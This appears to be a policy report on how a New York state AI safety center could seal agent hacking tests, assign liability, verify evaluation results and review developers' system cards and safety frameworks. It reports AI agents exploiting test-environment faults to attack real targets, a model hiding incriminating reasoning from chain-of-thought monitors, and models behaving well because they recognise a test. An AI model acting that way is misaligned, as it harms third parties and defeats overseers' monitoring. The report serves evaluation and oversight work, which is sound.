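These organizations have more experience of testing agents than any state center, and their accidents had fairly ordinary causes. Test environments had connections to the outside world that their builders had not intended or had not completely blocked. A task could look impossible by permitted means, which made a persistent agent more likely to try others. In some cases the agent may have misunderstood which systems it had permission to attack. Even a model with no hidden aim can be dangerous if it is good at hacking and keeps trying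 to finish its task in an environment where testers have left a way out.

The more runs a test includes, the more likely it is that an agent will exploit a fault in the environment. If agents exploit a fault once in 1,000 runs on average, a tester who tries the environment 20 times will almost certainly miss it, but there is an 86% chance that at least one agent will exploit it in 2,000 runs.

### Sealing and watching a test

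A tester can't disconnect the whole test from the internet when the model is closed, because the model runs on the developer's servers. It is safer to run the harness on one machine that can connect only to the developer's API, and to put the agent's tools and the simulated targets on other machines with no route to the internet. When the model issues a command, the harness passes it to the isolated machines and sends the result back. The model can act only on those machines, provided the harness does not pass on anything else.

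The center can take the whole system offline when it tests an open-weight model, but it should still not run a hacking test on a computer it shares with hundreds of other researchers. Empire AI could run the model for tests that don't involve attacking a target, but simulated attacks should run on separate equipment.

Before its first hacking test, a center should at least:

- block every outside connection by default, using equipment that the agent cannot control, and allow only the few it needs
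- have a security specialist try to get out of the environment before each new test and after every change to it
- use invented companies, people and passwords, because an agent that finds a real password may use it
- confirm that the task has a permitted solution, state that anything unlisted is off limits, and give the agent a way to stop and report that it is stuck
- keep separate runs from communicating, unless the test is about how agents work together
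- limit each run's time, spending and number of agents
- record every action where the agent cannot alter the record, and have someone on duty who can stop all the runs at once
- decide in advance whom to call, day or night, if something gets out

Clear instructions help, but they can't replace the barriers. In UK AISI's simulation, they made GPT-6 Astra's unauthorized attacks much rarer without ending them.

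Watching agents around the clock is expensive, because keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays. Zero Energy's median run lasted over 15 hours, so a center would need night shifts even if it started runs in the morning. A center that can't afford night shifts should pause its agents when the staff go home.

Software can do some of the monitoring, but people have to review what it flags. If 2,000 runs involve 200 actions each and the software flags 1% of the actions, someone must review 4,000 of them. At two minutes each, that takes 133 hours and costs about $13,300 at the example's hourly rate, more than half the cost of the tokens. Less sensitive software would save money but might miss an important action.

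Sealing a test also makes it less realistic. An agent with no internet connection can't download the tools an attacker would use, and it may recognize that it is being tested. Testers can supply copies of common tools and simulate the outside world, as UK AISI did for GPT-6 Astra. Some loss of realism will remain, and the center should report it along with the score.

### Who is liable if a test gets out

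Because Binghamton is part of SUNY, a company harmed by one of its tests would generally have to seek damages from New York State in the Court of Claims, where a judge decides the case without a jury. For negligence, the company would normally have 90 days to file a claim or give notice of one. A company in Texas would probably have to use the same court, because states are largely immune from private damages suits in federal court and in other states' courts.

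The company would have to show that the center failed to take reasonable care. After the incidents of 2026, the center could hardly argue that an escape was unforeseeable. Evidence that it had tested its barriers and kept someone on watch would help its defense. State law generally requires New York to defend employees sued for acts within the scope of their jobs and to cover the damages, except for intentional wrongdoing. Federal computer crime law mainly targets intentional access, so prosecutors would have difficulty making a case over an accident. Staff who saw an agent attacking a real company and let it continue would be in a much weaker legal position.

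NYCAIRR's structure complicates this. A Cornell scientist might write the test harness, a Binghamton employee might start the run, and the model might be on Empire AI's machines, so each institution could blame the others after an accident. People can sue Cornell, a private university, in the ordinary courts. The Empire AI consortium is also a separate corporation, and *Ground Lease* (King, 2025) describes a plan for it to lease land from SUNY for its computing center.

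NYCAIRR should settle responsibility for accidents in writing before its first hacking test. Each test environment should have one institution that is responsible for it and has the authority to shut it down. Agreements with developers should say who pays if a model gets out because of a fault in the developer's software, and who warns the victims. The RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would probably not cover NYCAIRR's own accidents, because the act exempts academic research at accredited universities. NYCAIRR could adopt the same deadline voluntarily. Otherwise, it would have trouble criticizing a company for reporting late.

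## How a center's own results can be checked

New York has not publicly named anyone to check NYCAIRR's findings. In January, SUNY announced a gift, capital funding and a search for leaders, but no outside reviewer. Reports of the November launch name the interim co-directors and the computing supplier. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* says the center will provide "objective evidence for public policy decisions", but neither it nor the reports by CBS News and Engadget say who would check that evidence. The center may have made arrangements that it hasn't announced.

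In *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, Spangler (2026) put "independent" in quotation marks, perhaps only because he was quoting the governor's office. At the launch, Hochul said, "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word." The same reasoning supports checking a laboratory's results when they may influence state law.

The table lists seven checks in the order a center would encounter them. The costs are rough assumptions for the example test, which uses 2,000 runs, $24,000 in tokens and staff time at $100 an hour.

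| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol registered in advance | Rules chosen to suit the results | A bad test carried out as planned | Three days' work, $2,400 |
| Released code and transcripts | Scoring bugs, cheating, odd prompts | Runs the center left out | Two weeks' work, $8,000 |
| Second grader | Vague rules and careless grading | Mistakes in the rules themselves | 200 transcripts at 15 minutes each, $5,000 |
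| Developer's review | Wrong version, wrong settings | Errors that flatter the model | About ten working days' delay |
| Peer review | Weak statistics and overstated conclusions | Most errors in the code or data | Several months' delay |
| Rerun elsewhere | Undocumented choices and faults in one laboratory's setup | Flaws in the shared tasks | $24,000 in tokens and two weeks' work |
| Accreditation | Poor records, untrained staff, unvalidated methods | Whether the test asks the right question | Most of one salary a year, plus fees |

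### Registering the plan

The center registers a protocol by giving an outside archive a dated copy before the first run. The Open Science Framework, a free service, lets researchers keep a registration private for up to four years, so the center can register its plan without revealing it to the developer in advance.

If the tasks must stay secret for longer, the center can publish a hash of the task file, which is a short string that a program computes from the file's contents. Nobody can work backward from the hash to the tasks, and changing one character of the file produces a different hash. When the center later releases the file or shows it to a reviewer, anyone who has it can recompute the hash to confirm that the file is unchanged.

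There is some evidence from medicine that registering a study's main outcome in advance matters. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin compared large American trials of heart disease treatments. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, when registration was required, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

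A center will sometimes have to depart from its plan, for example because a server fails halfway through. That is fine if the report lists and explains every departure.

### Opening the records

In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Kapoor and Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, found a mistake that the percentages alone could not have revealed. They looked at the data the researchers had released and noticed that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so the drop reflected a change in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of ability. A revised test that included composite numbers showed a drop from 84% to 51%.

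Outsiders can check the center's scoring by reading a random sample of the transcripts. If the center mis-scored 3% of the 2,000 transcripts, a critic who checks 100 of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

A center could still release only the runs it likes. If it numbers every run before starting it, readers can see whether any are missing. The center also has to protect the tasks it wants to reuse. A reasonable compromise is to release half of the tasks and keep the rest for testing future models.

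### Second graders, developers and peer reviewers

The person or AI model that grades the answers a second time should not see the first grader's marks or, where possible, the name of the model being tested. This check is weaker than it looks when both graders are AI models following the same instructions, because they may make the same mistakes.

A developer's correction can be self-interested and still right, as OpenAI's complaint about ARC Prize's harness was. But a developer has much less reason to report an error that makes its model look good than one that makes it look bad.

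The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, sends the audited agency a draft report, normally allows no more than 30 days for comments, and prints the comments with the final report. NYCAIRR could similarly give developers ten working days to point out factual errors, publish whatever they write, and decide for itself what to change.

Peer reviewers are more likely to notice that a conclusion goes beyond the data, but they rarely rerun anything and often disagree. In 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent a sample of papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. NeurIPS takes about four months to decide, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The center could instead pay two outside reviewers to comment within two weeks, publish their comments with its report, and submit the work to a journal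 later.

### A rerun by another laboratory

A second laboratory can check whether the first one did what it reported by repeating the test with the same tasks and harness. It can instead write its own test of the same ability to see whether the conclusion holds when the test is designed differently. Writing a new test is more informative but takes far more work.

New York will have difficulty finding a second laboratory within the state to rerun its center's tests. The center draws on more than 80 scientists around the state, and Empire AI's members include Columbia, Cornell, New York University, the City University of New York, Rensselaer, Rochester and SUNY itself. If Cornell reruns a test from Binghamton, one part of the network is checking another. A university in another state, a nonprofit such as Transluce, or a national institute should do the rerun instead, and any of them would need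 its own computers.

Even an independent rerun can repeat a false result. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes secrecy that disclosure can fix, such as a trade secret, from cases in which the AI system adapts to its own evaluation. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a scenario as a test, it will probably do the same in the second laboratory, and the matching scores will look like confirmation. This risk is lower if the second laboratory writes at least some new scenarios, though a model that is very good at detecting tests might recognize those too.

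### When two laboratories disagree

Suppose two laboratories give the same model the bookkeeping job with the forbidden payroll folder. The first counts 12 failures in 200 runs, or 6%, and the second counts 24 in 200, or 12%. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, they pool the results to get an overall rate, p, of 36/400 = 0.09, and calculate

z = (0.12 − 0.06) / √(p(1 − p)(1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.06 / 0.0286 ≈ 2.1

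If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time. A more cautious calculation, which corrects for failures coming in whole numbers, gives about 5%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the laboratories can't rule it out.

The calculation also assumes that they used the same scenarios. If each wrote its own 20 scenarios and ran each scenario ten times, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, z would fall to about 0.9, and the choice of scenarios could easily explain the gap.

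The cheapest next step is to swap transcripts. Each laboratory grades the other's runs by its own rules, without running the model again. The results might look like this:

| | Failures by the first laboratory's rules | Failures by the second laboratory's rules |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory's 200 runs | 12 | 22 |
| Second laboratory's 200 runs | 13 | 24 |

Here the model did much the same thing in both places, and the gap comes from the grading. If the second grader flagged the same 12 runs as the first plus ten more, all ten disagreements go in one direction, which would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time if neither grader were stricter. Reading those ten transcripts might show that the second laboratory counts listing the names of the payroll files as opening the folder, while the first counts only opening a file. Both rates would then be correct, and a report should give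 both with their definitions.

If instead both graders found about 12 failures in the first set and 24 in the second, the runs would differ. The laboratories would compare the dates, version identifiers and settings. If the developer had updated the model between the two tests and still offered both versions, one laboratory could test both with the same harness. Each laboratory would also run the other's harness on the same version of the model, because one harness might repeat the rule about the folder every 50 steps while the other gives it only at the start.

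These reruns need to be larger than the original tests. With true rates of 6% and 12%, two sets of 200 runs would show a significant difference only about 55% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the laboratories need about 360 runs of each setup. Testing two versions with two harnesses takes four setups and about 1,440 runs, which cost roughly $17,000 at $12 per run. The two causes may also combine, for instance if only the newer version stops following the rule in the first harness.

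### What the joint exercises found

The international network of AI institutes has tried joint testing three times and learned mostly about testing methods. In the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, the institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether it invented answers unsupported by a supplied text, and on its ability in several languages.

For the second, led by Singapore, the institutes tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. According to the network's report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the reliability of AI graders compared with human ones varied too. The report recommends translations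 that fit the local culture, tougher checks on the graders' prompts, and clearer instructions for human graders.

The third exercise moved on to agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the cybersecurity tests. The network says its main concern was methodological problems, not the models' scores, because testing agents was so new.

The second exercise has the most practical lesson for New York. If the center tests a benefits chatbot in Spanish using an AI grader that it has validated only in English, a difference between the English and Spanish results could come from either the chatbot or the grader.

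Governments outside the network have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries from public information and finds most of them better prepared in their institutions than in evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report calls for tests that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Its contributors include the model developers Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, but this recommendation would expose their claims to scrutiny too.

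### When the model has changed or gone

Another laboratory can rerun a test of a closed model only while the developer still offers that model. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, an early code-writing model. Kapoor and Narayanan counted about 100 academic papers that relied on Codex. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept Codex available to them through a special program.

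A developer can also change a model that remains available. It may replace the version behind a product name, alter the model's hidden instructions, tighten a filter, or run the same weights with less precise arithmetic to save money. A second laboratory might then test what it believes is the same model and see different behavior.

Developers could solve much of this fairly cheaply by giving each version a dated name that never points to anything else, telling testers when they change a filter, and keeping retired versions available to accredited researchers for perhaps two years. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That makes a later rerun possible in principle, but outside testers would still need access to the model.

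A developer that doesn't want to reopen access to an old model could run a sealed set of tasks on it while an outside observer watches. If the developer refuses, the center's saved transcripts are the best remaining evidence. Others can regrade those, but they can't find out what the model would have done with a different prompt.

### When the test itself is wrong

Repeating a test doesn't fix errors in its tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, was for a long time a standard measure of coding ability. It was a cleaned-up version of an older set, and OpenAI had hired 93 programmers in 2024 to screen the problems.

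In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 benchmark problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose problems that models failed, but those problems alone make up about 16% of it. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Flawed tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so nobody can tell whether a score of 80% is too high or too low. OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in which tests people use, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

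Epoch's FrontierMath test consists of very hard problems written by professional mathematicians. In June 2026, Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable unless someone rescores the older models.

If experts make this many mistakes, a new state center should expect to make some too. Before using a task, it should have someone who didn't write it solve it from the instructions alone. After the test, staff should read the failed attempts, where errors in the scoring program are most likely to show up. They should also read a sample of the successes, since a faulty test may pass bad work. A small reward for outsiders who find errors in released tasks would probably be worth the cost.

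### Accreditation as a testing laboratory

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing laboratories, whether they analyze drinking water or check encryption products. An accreditation body, such as NIST's voluntary program, sends assessors to see whether the laboratory trains its staff, validates its methods, keeps adequate records, estimates uncertainty and handles complaints. The standard also requires a laboratory to identify threats to its impartiality and deal with them.

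Accreditation applies to particular kinds of tests. If NYCAIRR were accredited to test whether chatbots leak personal data, that would not cover its biology trials. The assessors would also have to find people who could judge an AI test, and the center might rewrite the test before the assessment began.

The standard expects laboratories to compare their results with others' where they can, often through proficiency testing, in which an organizer sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their answers. For AI, the sample could be an open-weight model with a fixed set of tasks. Suppose the organizer has established from thousands of runs that the model fails 9% of the time. If a laboratory does 200 runs, the failure rate it measures will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. A laboratory that reported 16% would be about 3.5 standard deviations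 from the established rate, and proficiency tests usually treat 3 or more as a failure.

This would catch a broken harness or an unusually strict grader before either affected a public finding, but it would be less useful for one-off tests of unreleased models. NYCAIRR probably shouldn't pay for accreditation in its first year, when its methods will change constantly, but it could follow the standard's rules on records and complaints from the start. A proficiency test with three or four other laboratories would be cheaper and help sooner.

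### Material that outsiders can't see

When the center withholds hazardous or confidential records, it can show them to a reviewer, but the reviewer must be free to disagree with the center.

Someone other than the center, perhaps a scientific society or a university outside New York, should choose the reviewer. The reviewer would sign a confidentiality agreement and read the records in a secure room. The center would hand over the full numbered list of runs, and the reviewer would choose which to open. If the center had misreported 5% of 600 runs, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the misreported runs. Hashes published before the review would show whether anyone had altered the files since.

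The reviewer would then publish a short signed statement covering what they read, whether the public summary is fair, and whether the center withheld anything that would change a reader's conclusion. The center could remove a hazardous detail from the statement, but not an unfavorable judgment. Two reviewers with different employers would be better than one, and three days' work from both would cost about $4,800 at the example's rate.

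Access to classified information requires a federal security clearance, which a federal agency has to sponsor, so a confidentiality agreement isn't enough. A center might find cleared scientists at the national laboratory that SUNY helps run for the US Department of Energy, although they would not be fully independent of SUNY. A reviewer from CAISI or another federal body would be more suitable for results involving nuclear weapons.

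### Donors and the governor

Tom Secunda, NYCAIRR's lead donor, also chairs the board of Empire AI, which supplies the center's computing. SUNY calls him Empire AI's "independent Chair", and in its announcement he asks for "independent, rigorous research". Nothing suggests that he has tried to influence a finding. But staff who wanted to criticize a company he cared about would have to consider both their funding and their access to computing.

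SUNY's announcement does not name the other donors. If one of them owned a large stake in an AI company, readers would want to know. The center could publish the donors' names and the terms of the gift, and promise that no donor sees results before the public does.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath test shows the harm late disclosure can do. OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of its problems, but Epoch did not say so publicly until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on it. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and later admitted it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote them. Many people trusted the score less, even though there was no proof of cheating.

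Governor Hochul has conflicting interests in what the center finds. According to Slashdot, she presented it as part of "holding big tech accountable". CBS News reports that she plans to look for further ways to strengthen the state's AI laws, which an alarming result would help her do. She also wants New York to lead the country in AI innovation, and a reassuring result about a company that employs New Yorkers would help with that.

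The governor has real influence over SUNY because she appoints 15 of its 18 trustees, with the state senate's consent. SUNY has already attached a harmless condition to the capital money, requiring Binghamton to change its branding to fit SUNY's name and logo. Tenured professors, however, are hard to dismiss, and those at Columbia and Cornell don't work for the state. Engineers on short contracts have much less protection.

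Federal statistical agencies publish figures such as the unemployment rate on dates fixed long in advance, so politicians can't hold back bad ones. NYCAIRR could similarly announce the publication date when it registers a test. It could also keep a public list of the tests state officials asked for, including those it declined.

### Faculty ties and access

Many of the best-qualified professors consult for AI companies, receive research grants from them, hold their shares or send them students as interns. Excluding them all would remove much of the expertise the center needs. Federal rules for health research already require scientists to report financial interests above $5,000 that relate to their work. The center could use the same threshold, publish the declarations, and bar anyone with a tie to a developer from designing or grading tests of models made by that developer or its rivals.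 With 80 scientists to choose from, it should usually find someone without a conflict.

Dependence on developers for access is harder to fix. If a company gave the center three weeks with one model and then, after a critical report, only three days with the next, the staff would understand that criticism could reduce their access, even without an explicit threat. An agreement that fixes access for several releases in advance would help, as would publishing how much time each developer allowed. The center should also keep a substantial program of tests on public products and open-weight models, so that it would still have work to publish if a company cut off its access.

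### The complaints about Britain's institute

UK AISI has more money, better access and a longer record than any state center, but critics still question its mandate. It is part of a government department and has no founding statute, so ministers can change its job. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that this left out harms people were already experiencing. The government replied that the institute's work would not change and that the new name clarified its focus on serious security risks.

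That reply is fair about the technical work, because a specialist body can't cover everything and the institute has since studied sycophancy and whether chatbots admit to being AI. But a minister still decided which harms counted, and New York's governor could make that decision for NYCAIRR.

Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI, including UK AISI, on principles from political theory. Two of these principles are that a body should justify its decisions in terms the people affected could accept, and that those people should be able to challenge the decisions effectively. Across the six cases, he finds more consistent strain on these two principles than on the ability to correct an AI system or to withstand a crisis.

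Rost made all the ratings himself and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. He says his sample can't separate the effects of more capable AI from the effects of younger and weaker institutions. Defenders of UK AISI could argue that ministers answer to Parliament, which gives the institute more democratic backing than a private tester has. The institute has also published things that embarrassed it, including its own agents' attacks on real targets and its wrong forecast about Zero Energy. That is some evidence that a government body can report honestly without a statute.

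The US Food and Drug Administration scores better on accountability in Rost's comparison. It publishes summaries of its decisions on medical devices, holds public meetings of outside advisers, keeps an open database of harmful events, and can order recalls. NYCAIRR cannot order recalls, but it could do the other three. It could also let developers and residents challenge a finding in writing, have an outside panel answer within 60 days, and publish a correction when the panel upholds the challenge.

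## Checking what developers report about their models

A developer's system card needs the same scrutiny as a state center's report, but an outsider has less to work with because the developer holds the model, the tests and the transcripts. The practical approach is to check one claim at a time. The checker rewrites the claim so that evidence could disprove it, finds what the developer offers in support, reruns whatever tests public access allows, and lists the questions that only internal records could answer.

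### One claim from a 2026 system card

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. "Better aligned" could cover anything from refusing to write malware to admitting a mistake, so no single test could prove it wrong. The evidence comes from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Someone could check the narrower claim that Astra seriously misbehaves about half as often as Sol on programming work like OpenAI's own.

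The number of tasks is large, but the precision of "half" depends on the number of flags. If two models run the same number of tasks and receive a and b flags, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from (a/b) ÷ k to (a/b) × k, where

k = e^(1.96√(1/a + 1/b))

With 200 flags for Astra and 400 for Sol, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of Astra's flags to Sol's is 0.42 to 0.59, so Astra is clearly better. With 5 and 10 flags, the interval is 0.17 to 1.46, so Astra could be worse. A checker should therefore look for the counts first.

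The number of flags also depends on how well the monitoring system detects each model's misbehavior. If it caught 80% of Sol's misbehavior but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if the two models misbehaved equally often. Such a gap is plausible because OpenAI itself found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The problem is serious if the monitor relied on the models' reasoning and smaller if it relied on their actions.

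A center with an ordinary account can't rerun OpenAI's internal tasks, but it can write similar ones and give them to both models. For example, it might ask each model to fix a bug, forbid the model to touch the passwords stored in the same folder, and log what the model does. If Sol misbehaved in 1% of runs and Astra in 0.5%, the center would need about 4,700 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $12 a run, the test would cost more than $110,000. Harder tasks that provoked misbehavior in 10% and 5% of runs would need only 435 runs of each model, for a total cost of about $10,400, but they would measure how the models behave under pressure rather than in routine work.

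UK AISI has tested behavior under pressure, and Astra did much worse than Sol in its simulated supply-chain attacks. This result makes "better aligned" a poor general description of Astra, though it doesn't refute the narrow claim about programming.

| Part of the claim | What an outsider can do | What only OpenAI's records could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Astra received half as many flags | Calculate the uncertainty from any published counts | Whether OpenAI counted every run |
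| Flags track misbehavior | Run both models on new tasks and log their actions | How much misbehavior the monitor missed in each model |
| The simulation resembles real work | Very little | Logs of how staff use the models |
| OpenAI tested the version it released | Compare version names, if OpenAI gives them | The dates and settings of the runs |
| Astra is better aligned in general | Look for tests that disagree | Unpublished tests of other kinds of behavior |

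If OpenAI would share only one thing, the center should ask for a large random sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag. If graders read 300 of Astra's unflagged runs and found nothing wrong, the monitor could still have missed misbehavior in 1% of all the unflagged runs, or about 540 in 54,000.

The center should publish a separate verdict on each part of the claim. Those verdicts can include "nobody outside the company can check this," which isn't an accusation. A new Illinois law will make the early steps a little easier. It requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in a machine-readable format, so a center could automatically collect the figures from every company's card and notice when one stops reporting a test.

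### Reviewing safety frameworks for New York

Safety frameworks need checking as well as system cards. The Paypers reported that NYCAIRR is supposed to help DIGIT review the frameworks. CBS News and Engadget covered the center's launch without mentioning this task, and it is still unclear how NYCAIRR and DIGIT will divide the work.

DIGIT's own role is not much clearer. In a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Governor Hochul's office promised that DIGIT "will assess large frontier developers". That sounds like judging their safety practices, but it could also mean charging them fees, since WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* includes "pay assessments" among the developers' duties.

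According to WRFA, staff from the state's financial regulator with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI are already working on the law. They can tell whether a framework contains a promise, and NYCAIRR's scientists could judge whether keeping it would achieve anything. For example, a company might promise to hold back a model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, and to measure this with a multiple-choice quiz. A lawyer would find both a threshold and a test in that promise, but a biologist would object that the quiz doesn't measure whether a novice can succeed in a laboratory.

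A reviewer can also compare versions of a developer's framework. Large developers must publish material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, so the center could keep a dated copy of each version and mark every promise that became weaker. If "we will pause" turned into "we may consider pausing", the center could tell the public in a two-line note. A reviewer can also compare the framework with the system card to see whether the company reported every test it promised to run.

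None of this shows whether the company does what it says. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

### How the frameworks have scored

New York could use an existing method to grade developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), produced for the research group SaferAI, grades 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, the passages used as evidence, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disputes its grade can point to the exact passage or reasoning it disagrees with.

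The ideal framework behind the criteria is a set of if-then rules. The company states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It picks a measurable danger threshold, such as a score on a hacking test, and commits to safeguards of a stated strength if a model reaches it. If the company can't put those safeguards in place, it stops developing or deploying the model until it can.

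Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 companies would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied the best of its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and deciding how much is acceptable | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
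| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

The gap in governance is the hardest to excuse, because any company can appoint a senior risk officer or have its internal auditors review safety, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks well. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most had almost nothing on finding dangers they had not already listed.

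Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. They also found that some companies had weakened promises in later versions without a clear justification.

The researchers acknowledge that the grades have limits. They measure whether a commitment appears in the document, not whether it is good or the company keeps it, and scoring involves judgment. The scores also date from 2025, and companies revise their frameworks. If New York adopted the criteria, companies could raise their grades by adding sentences. Public grading would still be useful, because graders would mark down the vague promises that the RAISE Act rewards.

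### Illinois will require an audit every year

Illinois has gone further than grading documents by requiring an independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require such an audit.

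The final text of the Illinois bill requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

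The auditor has the right to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published with redactions. NYCAIRR has no such right in New York. The company may still require the auditor to read the material on company premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor working from memory will find it harder to notice that two documents disagree.

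The auditor's report must say whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are entitled only to the redacted version. The law exempts any unredacted copies they hold from open-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

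The audit provision sets no automatic penalty for an unfavorable report. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act provides for civil penalties but gives private citizens no right to sue. An unfavorable audit would therefore matter mainly if it led the attorney general to act or embarrassed the company.

The larger weakness is that the developer writes much of what the auditor checks its compliance with. A developer that promised weak tests, ran them and reported them accurately could pass. The audit provision doesn't require the auditor to rerun a test or judge its quality, although a conscientious auditor might do both.

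### California regulates the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two related California bills on 9 September 2026. They set rules for auditors but do not require developers to hire one.

Senate Bill 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, with help from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The office of Senator McNerney, who authored the bill, calls it a voluntary framework. A designated organization may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the outcome.

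Under an earlier version of the bill, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when it injured someone, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it. This removes the temptation to shop for an easy certificate, but also much of the reason to pay for an audit.

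The law's definition of an AI auditor includes academic institutions and doesn't require them to be in California. A university center such as NYCAIRR could therefore apply for designation, although it would have to decide whether to take money from the companies it tests.

Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with state AI rules without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't examine their own earlier work or assign someone who held a responsible job in the audited area at the company within the previous 12 months. They must list anything they could not assess and any gaps in their access, and keep their evidence for at least ten years.

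An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law is weaker and bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 for large frontier developers | No | No, but auditors must register from 2029 |
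| Who picks and pays the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an assessment | Left to the parties; reasonable pay is allowed |
| What does the auditor see? | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | Whatever the parties agree | Whatever the parties agree; the auditor must report gaps |
| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted report | The state's criteria for designating auditors | The auditor's registration details, not its findings |
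| What follows a bad result? | Possible action by the attorney general | Nothing automatic; a court may consider the audit | Nothing automatic for the company; an auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration |

### How much assurance each kind of check gives

The term "independently audited" could describe a week spent testing a chatbot or six months spent working inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organization.

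AAL-1 reflects the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine company-wide risk more broadly. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any important deception by the company.

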